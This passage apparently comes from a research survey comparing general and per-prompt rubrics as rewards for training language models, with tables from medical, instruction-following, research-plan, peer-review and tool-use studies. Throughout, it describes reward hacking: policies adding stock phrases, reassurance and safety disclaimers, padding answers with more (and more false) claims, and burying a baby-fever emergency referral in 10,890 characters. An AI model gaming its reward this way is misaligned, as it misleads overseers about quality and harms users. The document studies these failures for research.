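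The benefit also varies with the judge. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on their synthetic medical data with four judges, implicit per-prompt rubrics beat rubric-free rating by 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.1 with the 14-billion version and 4.7 with the 7-billion version. They conclude that rubrics help small judges most, though the 14-billion model barely benefited.

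### Everyday instructions

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares the two kinds of criteria on a broader mix of requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots. It uses DPO to further train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges the responses in one of three ways: giving an overall score with a single prompt, rating UltraFeedback's four fixed aspects (such as helpfulness), or scoring the response against a checklist for that instruction.

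| Benchmark | Before training | Overall score | Four fixed aspects | Checklists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, average (%) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (%) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met (%) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (% wins) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 44.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval (% wins) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 36.2 |
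| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 33.4 | 38.7 | 37.1 |

IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response meets the constraints in an instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use general requests and measure how often a judge prefers the model's response over GPT-4's.

The checklist policy scored highest on all three constraint benchmarks and was the only policy to improve on every row. The FollowBench average for the four fixed aspects is doubtful. The paper gives it as 72.6%, but the five scores behind it average 70.1%, and three of the five are identical to those of the overall-score policy. This looks like a copying error, and whether the fixed aspects helped or hurt on this benchmark depends on which figure is right. The share of individual constraints met, which the paper reports separately, fell from 82.6% to 80.8% with the fixed aspects and rose to 84.4% with checklists.

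One of the paper's examples, a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, shows how a general judgement can fail. When asked for an overall score, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled string of fragments from several languages. When it used the checklist, which tested for an accurate and complete translation, it gave them 95.2 and 0. A training pair in which both responses get full marks gives the policy no useful signal, and might teach it the wrong thing if a small random difference decides which response counts as better.

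On general requests, checklists have a smaller lead over the fixed aspects, and it depends on whether the benchmark adjusts for length or style. Checklists lead by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval but trail by 1.6 after the adjustment for length. On Arena-Hard, the adjustment for style reduces their lead from 1.8 points to 0.5. These drops would be expected if the checklist policy wrote longer or more heavily formatted responses, which judges tend to favour. A longer response can more easily meet a criterion that requires it to cover several effects, as in the dyspraxia checklist.

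The checklist policy had another advantage. For requirements that a program can check exactly, such as a keyword or a number of commas, the researchers generated a small program and averaged its result with the judge's score, which they did not do for the other two judging methods. Without the programs, the FollowBench score was 73.8% instead of 75.3%, so the lead over the fixed aspects shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.2 if the printed 72.6% is right, or from 5.2 to 3.7 if the average should be 70.1%. Removing the programs also raised the score on format constraints from 64.0% to 68.7% and lowered it on content constraints from 66.4% to 55.2%. Programs should help with format and make little difference to content, so the scores for individual constraint types are probably very noisy. The paper nevertheless relies on them when it concludes that checklists help most with content.

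The winning per-prompt checklists all included the same universal criterion, so the experiment compares four general criteria with a mixture of one general criterion and several prompt-specific ones.

The same paper shows that agreement with human preferences, which RubricBench measures, is a poor guide to training. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the checklists were right on 80.7% of the hard chat pairs, while Skywork, a reward model trained on preference data, was right on 89.9%. Yet DPO with Skywork's choices lowered the policy's FollowBench score to 69.5%, while DPO with the checklists raised it to 75.3%. Skywork's choices did produce the better policy for open conversation, which scored 41.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The 22 to 28 points that judges gained from expert rubrics on RubricBench may therefore not carry over to policies trained with those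 judges.

### Research plans

The experiments so far compared a general rubric with per-prompt rubrics. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) also trained a policy on both at once. Each prompt describes a research goal, and the policy must write a plan for reaching it. A language model extracted the goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for each goal. The researchers added seven general guidelines, such as giving specific detail, justifying the approach, and avoiding overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. For each criterion, the judge lists any guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates. The criterion counts as met only if the list is empty.

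The ablation used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the results on held-out goals:

| Criteria used in training | Criteria met (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Ten goal-specific criteria only | 19.8 ± 0.9 |
| Seven general guidelines only | 20.9 ± 0.7 |
| Both | 29.7 ± 0.9 |

Here the general guidelines did about as well as the specific criteria, or slightly better. The gains from the medical rubrics and reference answers overlapped, which suggested that they supplied similar help. The goal-specific criteria and the guidelines seem to supply different help, since their separate gains of 8.9 and 7.8 points nearly add up to the 17.7 points that the policy gained from both. For example, a plan can mention every required component but stay vague about all of them, and a detailed, well-argued plan can still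 ignore one of the user's constraints.

The test favours the combined policy because Claude applied the criteria and guidelines together, as in that policy's training. Goel and colleagues therefore also had judge models compare the plans using the instructions written for human annotators. The judges preferred the combined policy's plans to the guidelines-only policy's in 63.4% of comparisons and to the criteria-only policy's in 69.1%. By this measure, the guidelines-only policy again did slightly better than the criteria-only policy, although the researchers didn't compare the two directly.

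The combined policy did much worse on feasibility, with judges finding its plans more feasible in only 16.2% of comparisons with the guidelines-only policy and 28.6% with the criteria-only policy. A larger model trained with both kinds of criteria showed a similar weakness when 25 machine learning researchers compared its plans with the untrained model's for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of comparisons, but found them more feasible in only 36.4% and clearer to carry out in 43.7%. One of the seven guidelines explicitly covers efficiency, so including a quality in a rubric didn't ensure that training improved it.

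### Peer reviews

*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest lead for per-prompt rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to identify a weakness in a scientific paper and to suggest how to fix it. They first trained it on examples adapted from real reviews and the paper authors' replies, then compared three rewards for further training with GRPO. GPT-5.4 scored the results.

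| Reward in the second stage | Identifying weaknesses | Suggesting fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| One general rubric per task | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Rubric-free judging | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Per-prompt rubrics | 69.3 | 73.4 |

Per-prompt rubrics beat the general ones by 8.6 points on the first task and 12.4 on the second. Training with the general rubrics hardly changed the policy, and judging without a rubric worked better. One possible reason is that the first stage had already taught the policy to write fluent comments in the right format. If most of its responses met the general criteria, GRPO had few differences in reward to learn from. A judge without a rubric could still prefer a comment that named the missing experiment to one that asked for "more experiments".

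As in the medical runs, the per-prompt rubrics contained extra information. GPT-5.4 wrote each one after reading a human-written reference, a reference it wrote itself and several of the policy's responses. These texts showed which revision the rubric should require and which mistakes the policy tended to make. The rubrics also gave no reward to a response that violated a hard constraint.

GPT-5.4 also wrote the per-prompt rubrics, provided most of the reward and scored the test. A policy that learned to produce what GPT-5.4 scores highly would therefore do well even if its reviews weren't useful to anyone. People with peer review experience compared the final model's output with that of other systems, and their preferences largely matched GPT-5.4's. But those comparisons didn't include the policy trained with the general rubrics, so only GPT-5.4's scores support the 12-point lead.

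### Tool use, checked by programs

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, trained with rubrics on tasks where a program can check success, but used the program only for testing. Their main benchmark is AppWorld, a simulated environment in which a model completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates nine apps. The policy, Qwen3.6-27B, trained on 90 tasks, and GPT-5.4 was the judge. In one condition, every task used the same fixed rubric. In the other, the judge wrote criteria for each task, read the policy's six attempts, and added criteria for subgoals or failures it found in them. It then dropped any criterion that all the attempts had passed.

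Gandhi and colleagues combined per-prompt and general rubrics with a technique for distributing credit among the steps of an attempt. Ordinary GRPO rewards or discourages every step equally. In their method, the judge cites the steps responsible for each verdict. If an attempt scores above average, the update favours the steps cited for passed criteria. If it scores below average, the update mainly discourages the steps cited for failed ones. For example, if an above-average attempt has a login step cited for two passes and a payment step cited for one pass and one failure, the login step gets twice as much credit as the payment step.

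The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The challenge set uses apps that didn't appear in training, and τ-bench is a separate test of customer service, here for a bank.

| Reward in training | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| AppWorld's own tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| General rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Per-task rubrics | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
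| General rubric with step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Per-task rubrics with step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

Without step credit, the two kinds of rubric perform about equally well. Per-task rubrics are ahead by 1.0 and 0.3 points on two tests and behind by 1.2 on the third. One point on the 168-task normal set is fewer than two tasks. On a stricter measure, which counts a scenario only if every related task succeeds, per-task rubrics score 64.9% on the normal set, compared with 59.9% for the general rubric, and 40.6% on the challenge set, compared with 42.4%.

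With step credit, per-task rubrics score higher on all three tests, by 1.7 to 3.4 points. Task-specific criteria may be easier to trace to particular steps. If the model fails to read every page of a list, the failure happens at an identifiable point in the attempt, while a judgment about general efficiency could apply to most of it. But changing the judge made as much difference as changing the rubric. When the policy acted as its own judge in the best set-up, its score on the normal set fell from 85.3% to 81.1%, the same as with the general rubric and GPT-5.4 as judge.

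The general rubric may have done well because AppWorld tasks are similar enough that a careful author can write one list of good habits that applies to nearly all of them. Medical questions vary much more in what a correct answer has to contain. The per-task rubrics also changed as the policy changed, so their small lead could come from keeping up with the policy's mistakes rather than from being specific to the task.

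### Other explanations for the gap

Per-prompt rubrics are usually longer than general ones, which can let them separate responses more finely. Those in *Rubrics as Rewards* average 7.5 criteria, compared with four in the general rubric. But many of those criteria have no effect at any given point in training. *RuACT* (2026) examined about 123,000 verdict records from a GRPO run with these medical rubrics and a different policy, Qwen3-4B. In 35.7% of cases, every sampled response met the criterion's intent, and in another 25.2%, none did, so the criterion couldn't help GRPO tell the responses apart. That left an average of about three active criteria per prompt.

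The number of criteria also can't explain the results Gunjal and colleagues got when they kept only the essential criteria. In their medical dataset, this would leave about 2.4 criteria per prompt, fewer than in the general rubric. If the HealthBench rubrics were similar, the policy trained on them did better with fewer criteria, scoring 35.6% against 29.0% for the general rubric in the earlier version of the paper. Weights don't explain the gap either, since removing the importance labels from the per-prompt rubrics did no harm. The essential criteria benefited from reference answers, so the content of the criteria is still the most likely explanation. A direct test would give the general rubric's judge the same reference answers and let it use implicit aggregation, with nothing else changed.

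The choice of test matters more. HealthBench awards points for meeting physicians' criteria for each prompt, and InFoBench counts the requirements that a response meets. A policy trained to collect points on one set of per-prompt lists should do well on another, even if covering every likely point makes its responses less useful. In these experiments, per-prompt rubrics have a much smaller or less consistent lead on other kinds of test, such as multiple-choice questions, general chat and AppWorld's programs. IFEval is an exception. A program checks its constraints, yet the checklist policy beat the fixed-aspects policy by 4.0 points. However, the checklist policy's training also included programs that checked constraints.

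None of the experiments shows which kind of rubric is harder to exploit. Measuring that would require tracking the proxy reward and a reference judgement during training under each kind of rubric, to see when they diverge. Most of these papers report only the final policy's test scores. Under DPO, which the checklist experiment used, the judge doesn't score new responses from the policy during training, so a good result is little evidence of how well the same checklists would resist exploitation under GRPO.

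Goel and colleagues compared the two measures over time, but for training that used both kinds of criteria together. The 30-billion-parameter policy kept improving according to its training judge, a frozen copy of the original model, but from about update 120 it no longer improved according to Claude Sonnet 4. By then the plans had begun to include superfluous details, which may have inflated the training judge's scores. On cost and effort, the plans were getting better according to the training judge but worse according to Claude. The researchers used the version from update 100 for their main results.

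Each smaller policy in the ablation is also the version that Claude scored highest on the validation set. This was update 100 for each policy trained on one kind of criteria and update 200 for the policy trained on both. The scores of 19.8% and 20.9% therefore describe each single-rubric policy at its highest validation score. If either policy later declined while its training reward kept rising, the comparison would not show it.

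## How does training exploit one rubric used for every prompt?

A criterion that applies to every prompt can't be very specific about what a good response to any one prompt should contain. With the general rubric that Gunjal and colleagues used, the judge assesses whether a response is "genuinely helpful", and so has to decide what would help. If the judge tends to favour headings, a confident tone or a closing offer of further advice, responses with those features earn more reward, and the policy learns to produce them even though they aren't in the rubric.

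*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model trained to write research reports from web searches, measured how specific different rubrics are. It calls a criterion assertive if it states what the response should contain, such as two named benchmarks, and descriptive if it only gives a topic, such as "benchmarks". A response can meet a descriptive criterion by mentioning the topic superficially or by making something up. None of the general criteria it examined were assertive. When a model wrote criteria for individual questions without searching the web, only 22% were assertive. Many per-prompt criteria therefore also depend on the judge's tastes, though their topics change from prompt to prompt.

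### One trick, many prompts

A general rubric also lets the policy reuse any exploit it finds across prompts. As a hypothetical example, suppose a general rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and the policy finds that opening with "According to current guidelines" makes the judge pass responses on correctness that it would otherwise fail. If this works on every prompt, it adds 0.25 to the average reward.

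Now suppose each prompt has its own rubric with eight equally weighted criteria. The same phrase earns credit on one criterion for 10% of the prompts, perhaps because only those rubrics mention guidelines. Saying more earns credit on one criterion for 80% of the prompts.

| Trick | Gain where it works | Share of prompts | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock phrase, general rubric | 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 |
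| Stock phrase, per-prompt rubrics | 0.125 | 10% | 0.0125 |
| Saying more, per-prompt rubrics | 0.125 | 80% | 0.10 |

Switching to per-prompt rubrics weakens narrow tricks more than habits that suit most rubrics. The stock phrase earns a twentieth of the reward it did before. Longer responses keep much of their advantage because they are more likely to include whatever a presence-based criterion requires, even if the policy has no information about that criterion.

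GRPO narrows these differences because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. If half of the responses to a prompt use a trick and all are otherwise equally good, those with the trick get +1 and the rest get −1, whether the trick is worth 0.25 or 0.125. A trick's strength then depends only on the share of prompts where it earns reward. The stock phrase is ten times as strong under the general rubric as under per-prompt rubrics, instead of twenty times, and saying more is 80% as strong as the general-rubric trick, instead of 40%. Real responses also differ in other ways, so the true ratios probably lie between those with and without this division.

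A policy could also learn to use a trick selectively. Suppose the phrase works only on questions about drug doses, which make up a tenth of the prompts. The policy could learn to recognise those questions and use the phrase only there, though it would learn more slowly because only one prompt in ten would reward the phrase. The average gain of 0.0125 understates the risk for those questions.

The illustration also assumes that a trick doesn't lower the score on other criteria. When it does, a general rubric can have an advantage. One of the four criteria used by Gunjal and colleagues requires a concise response. If padding satisfies the completeness criterion but fails the concision one, the policy gains nothing from it on any prompt. However, their instructions for writing medical rubrics suggest an optional concision criterion, with a weight of 0.3, only "if brevity is valued". If added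 to the bicarbonate rubric, it would be worth about 5% of the total, less than half of what the policy could gain by reciting the patient's blood values. The general rubric still discourages padding only if the judge notices it.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that a policy trained on per-prompt rubrics also learned to say more. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 6,400 chat prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The total rubric reward kept rising over 600 updates, but the win rate on Arena-Hard v2.0, a test of general chat, rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8% and then averaged 67.4% between updates 400 and 600. Scores on the criteria for conciseness fell steadily. In the responses that contributed to the decline in style, the researchers found that the policy listed irrelevant or redundant content, which raised the number of criteria it met.

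The rubrics included criteria for conciseness, so missing criteria don't fully explain this. The qualities that improved had much more weight in the rubrics than those that stagnated or declined, so the policy could lose the points for conciseness and still gain reward overall. The policy still ended up better than it started. The experiment had no general-rubric run for comparison, so it shows only that varying the criteria from prompt to prompt doesn't remove a habit that most of the criteria reward.

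### What a judge misses when the criteria are broad

A general rubric is easiest to exploit where the judge's own standards are weak. In the Spanish translation example from the last section, a judge asked for an overall score gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* averaged 25 scores for each response, so the judge must have given the garbled text full marks almost every time. The paper argues that a judge without specific criteria has to work out what matters as well as whether the response achieves it. This makes grading harder, but training on a judge's scores relies on grading being easier than writing.

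The other examples are less one-sided. The small program generated for the translation checklist also gave the garbled text 100, and only the judge's answers to the checklist questions separated it from the correct translation. On the question about dyspraxia and the fire service, one response switched from English to Chinese partway through. The judge with the broader instruction and no checklist distinguished the two responses more clearly, giving the switched one 0 and the intact one 100, while the judge with a checklist gave them 13.6 and 83.6.

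These grades don't show that the policy learned to write nonsense, because they are for candidate training responses. The policy trained on the overall scores did about as well on Arena-Hard as it had before training. DPO also uses a fixed set of pairs, so the policy couldn't repeatedly try garbled text to see whether it scored well, as it could have under GRPO.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested judges' preferences more systematically, using 419 pairs of responses in which only one response follows the instruction. In 319 of the pairs, the response that doesn't follow it is often the more attractive one. The researchers made many of these pairs by taking a similar but different instruction and pairing a strong model's or a person's answer to it with a weaker model's answer to the original instruction. A judge that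 favors polish over following the instruction will pick the wrong response.

GPT-4 picked the right response in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones, where human experts agreed with each other 95% of the time. The researchers then changed what they told the judge:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Accuracy on misleading pairs (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Choose the better response | 73.1 |
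| The same, with general rules | 80.8 |
| General rules, and reason before choosing | 76.6 |
| General rules, and criteria written for each instruction | 82.0 |

One of the general rules was to prioritize whether a response honestly carries out the instruction. The general rules added 7.7 points, and the instruction-specific criteria added only another 1.2. A short list of general rules can therefore correct a judge's preferences as well as leave room for them, if its author knows which ones to correct. Asking GPT-4 to reason first undid about half of the improvement, because the reasoning often strengthened its preference for the more polished response.

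The judges in this test are old, but a newer one has the same weakness. GPT-5.1 did little better than chance without a rubric on RubricBench, whose pairs are also chosen to mislead. Neither test measures how often a judge errs on ordinary training responses. Zeng and colleagues kept pairs that most of their ChatGPT-based judges got wrong, so the error rate during training could be much lower. But a policy can exploit even infrequent errors if they all favour the same feature. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a preference in the judge's scores in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and the policy exploited it in six of eight runs.

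### What developers have reported

Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper (2022) describes an early case of a policy learning a trick that works across many prompts. The researchers trained the policy to be harmless using the judgements of another model, which applied the same written principles to every prompt. When they trained it for too long, it sometimes became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance, such as telling users they were valued and cared for, to most of its responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. This reassurance is kind and harmless, and it suits nearly any distressing or hostile message, so broad principles give a judge little basis for marking it down. The researchers reworded some of the principles to discourage the harshness.

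This is what we would expect from the stock-phrase illustration, but the experiment isn't a clean test of general rubrics. The reward came from a separate preference model trained on the judgements, so the fault could have come from the principles, the judge or that preference model. The researchers also didn't train a second policy on principles written for each prompt.

Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes rules meant to prevent reward hacking. For tasks without checkable answers, the model compares its own responses using several sets of criteria. A fixed core set covers clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and staying objective and grounded. The rules against reward hacking forbid a response from opening with praise for the user or the question, and from explaining why it is a good response. A response could do either on any prompt, and either could raise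 its score without improving the answer. Human annotators also wrote criteria for particular kinds of instruction, so Kimi K2 didn't rely on a general rubric alone.

The developers acknowledge that their criteria may favour responses that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, because the rules discourage self-qualification and the core criteria reward clear, single answers. A criterion that prevents one trick can therefore encourage another across all prompts. A doctor asking about the bicarbonate dose would want to know that 150 mEq is a cautious starting point rather than a calculated target, but a policy that has learned to avoid hedging might leave that out.

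The Kimi K2 rules show that the developers expected or had seen these behaviours. Measuring how much the behaviours would have distorted training without the rules would take a second run with the rules removed and an independent assessment of both policies.

### Has anyone measured reward hacking under a general rubric?

Shao and colleagues write that, according to several works, scoring every response with a general rubric "suffers from reward hacking, where the model exploits biases in the judge". They cite *Rubrics as Rewards* and the paper by Zeng and colleagues, but neither paper demonstrates this.

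Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with a general rubric, and it scored lower than the best policies trained with per-prompt rubrics. They attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes that responses commonly make. That could lower scores without any hacking, if the policy learns too little from the rubric. They didn't compare the training reward with a reference judgement, which they would have needed to do to show hacking. They mention reward hacking only as a problem of training on human preferences.

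Zeng and colleagues found biases that a policy could exploit, which makes hacking plausible, but they did not train a policy. The biases were also strongest when the judge had no rules, and the general rules reduced them.

Shao and colleagues also ran their own comparison. They started from a policy that had already learned from example reports and trained it for 500 updates on scientific questions, using different fixed rubrics:

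| Rubric in training | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Per-prompt, written without a search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Per-prompt, written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The researchers say that the policy trained with the general rubric did worse than the starting policy, but its average score is 0.1 points higher. It gained 7.2 points on ScholarQA, a test of summarising scientific literature, and lost 1.5 to 3.6 points on the other three benchmarks. This could be a sign of hacking, if the policy learned habits that only some graders reward, or it could be the ordinary result of training on scientific questions and testing on health and general research. Per-prompt rubrics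 written without a search produced the same pattern, with a larger loss on HealthBench, so it isn't specific to general rubrics.

Across the project's training runs, the highest training reward didn't always come with the best benchmark results. Shao and colleagues suggest that policies may learn preferences specific to the training judge, or that the benchmarks test things the training rubrics don't. They think fixed per-prompt rubrics slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

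The opposite claim, that rubrics with specific yes/no checks reduce hacking, has similarly weak support. Zhang and colleagues make it in *RubricBench*, citing *Rubrics as Rewards* and the checklist paper among others. Neither of those two papers compared how much policies hacked general rubrics with how much they hacked per-prompt ones. The checklist researchers suspected hacking in their early runs, when policies trained on checklists wrote overviews instead of the requested responses.

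No published run from 2025 or 2026 seems to track both the training reward and a reference judgement under a single general rubric. Goel and colleagues tracked both for a policy trained on general guidelines and goal-specific criteria together, and Mahmoud and colleagues did so under per-prompt rubrics. The claim that general rubrics are easier to hack therefore rests on the reasoning about shared tricks, known biases in judges and a few developers' reports.

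The measurement is simple. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests the policy every 20 updates on prompts from outside the training distribution, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade each response. If one judge is always more generous, its whole curve is higher, but this can't make the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall. The procedure doesn't require per-prompt rubrics.

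To compare the two kinds of rubric fairly, researchers would also need a strong judge to compare the responses without any rubric. General criteria such as "correct" and "concise" cover almost any fault, so a stronger judge using the same general rubric could notice most of the ways a policy had fooled the training judge. With a per-prompt rubric, both judges could correctly agree that a response meets every criterion even if it contains a false claim that no criterion covers. If researchers only compared judges using the same rubric, they would detect most of the hacking under the general rubric but miss much of it under the per-prompt ones, and the general rubric would look worse than it is.

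## How does training exploit what a per-prompt rubric leaves out?

A response to the bicarbonate question could meet all seven criteria and also tell the doctor to save time by mixing the bicarbonate with calcium in the same infusion bag. This is dangerous because the two react and form a solid. No criterion mentions calcium, so the response would still score 1.0. The general rubric has a criterion against misleading factual errors, so a judge that could identify the reaction would lower the score to 0.75.

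This gap especially rewards the habit of saying more, described in the last section. A sentence that no criterion covers doesn't lower the reward, whether it is true or false, so a model earns the most by including everything that might match a criterion, up to the length limit.

A general correctness criterion only partly discourages this. It is a yes/no item, so once the judge has detected one error, further errors don't lower the score.

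### Better with the rubric, worse without it

In a May 2026 paper, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, measured how far training takes this strategy. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. They kept another 1,391 medical and 2,201 science prompts for testing. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public dataset in which language models write and refine the criteria. These rubrics are much longer than the bicarbonate one, with about 26 criteria each in a sample of 500.

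In both medicine and science, the researchers trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They chose these judges by comparing candidates with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both domains. The strong judge also matched medical experts' verdicts about as closely as the panel members did. If training with the strong judge goes wrong, misread criteria are unlikely to be the main reason.

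The panel then compared the model from the strong-judge medical run with the same model before rubric training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 of the 500 prompts. Of those 432, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304, and the reverse happened on only eight.

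For the comparison without the rubric, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

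All three panel members, rating separately, scored completeness higher but factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality lower. The instructions define a 5 for factual correctness as one or two incorrect claims and a 3 as three or four, so the drop in that score amounts to roughly one more false claim per response.

HealthBench scores alone would have hidden this, since the same policy's score rose from 21.4% to 31.6% over the run.

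Overall quality fell in all four runs. It fell more with the weak judge, whose mistakes add to the damage, but even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop using the same starting model and RubricHub's medical prompts, with a newer training judge. In rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model, the trained policy won 10.6% on the RubricHub test prompts and 22.1% on HealthBench prompts.

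Ryu and colleagues describe the problem in terms of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the wanted content that a response includes, and precision is the share of the response that is both correct and needed. A rubric score mostly measures recall. The calcium sentence lowers the response's precision but leaves its recall perfect.

### Nearly all the weight is on including things

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts by whether they check for the presence or absence of something. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight, absence-based ones 8.6%, and unclassified ones 1.1%. The table shows how often responses met each type before and after training with the strong judge.

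| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met before (%) | Met after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Style and communication | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
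| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers. Advice to see a doctor fits nearly any medical question, so a policy can add it whatever the details of the case. Mentioning a topic is almost as easy, but stating the right fact takes knowledge, and criteria that require the right fact improved much less. Of everything these rubrics reward, safety disclaimers are most like the stock phrase from the last section, because the same disclaimer can meet a criterion on many prompts.

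The 90.2% figure includes style criteria, which the researchers count as presence-based. But their example asks for "clear, jargon-free language", which a response meets partly by leaving jargon out. Without the style criteria, the presence-based share would be 78.9%. On HealthBench, the researchers classify 76.1% of criteria as presence-based and 22.5% as absence-based. The physicians' rubrics there include more criteria about what to avoid, but they still mostly reward inclusion.

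This imbalance is hard to avoid because an author can list the seven things a good bicarbonate answer contains, but can't list every false statement an answer might make. Xia and colleagues found broader gaps when they sorted RubricHub criteria into general dimensions of quality. For chat prompts, these were instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. Each prompt's rubric covered two to five dimensions, so some rubrics had no criteria for style or factual reliability.

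A separate measurement by Mahmoud and colleagues supports the idea that the policy is guessing which criteria apply. When they put the rubric into the untrained model's instructions, the panel gave its medical responses 75% of the available reward, compared with 25% without the rubric. Training never brought the score without the rubric close to 75%. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria, but it lacked information about which ones would apply. A policy without that information can raise its score by covering more possibilities, and the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during the run.

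### Does the imbalance cause the damage?

Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through eight saved versions of the policy to see what accompanied the higher scores. When a response met more presence-based criteria than usual for its prompt, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more incorrect claims (0.20). Pooling the prompts would hide this pattern because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors. Absence-based criteria had almost no relationship with length or the number of claims.

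The proportion of claims that were wrong, however, had no correlation with meeting presence-based criteria (−0.01). As its rubric score rose, the policy seems to have made more false claims because it made more claims overall, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong. If one claim in ten is wrong, a response with 10 claims has one error on average and a response with 30 has three.

The researchers say these correlations don't establish a cause. They trained each configuration only once, so some differences between runs could be due to chance. To test the explanation directly, they would have to train another policy on the same prompts with more weight on absence-based criteria.

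Their HealthBench results don't fill this gap. On HealthBench prompts, the scores judges gave without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points for overall quality and 0.42 for factual correctness. The paper finds these smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the policy had trained on RubricHub, so HealthBench's rubrics didn't influence what it learned to write. Those rubrics can explain why judges who used them favoured the trained model less strongly, but not why scores from judges without them fell less. The prompts are a more likely reason for the smaller drop, since responses to them grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the RubricHub prompts.

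After training, responses met the criteria for correctness slightly more often, even though the same panel rated factual correctness lower when it had no rubric. Only some prompts have such a criterion, so the two results don't cover the same responses. Judges may also be more lenient about errors when correctness is one of 26 items in a rubric. If so, the problem would be partly how judges read long rubrics, and adding absence-based criteria would help less than the weights suggest.

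### How adding up points rewards the wrong things

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, reports a similar reversal but attributes it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with three random seeds, using Doubao-mini as the judge. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the prompt-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

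Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, about four times their previous length. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy replied with 10,890 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt, one of which is that the emergency referral should not be buried in a long text.

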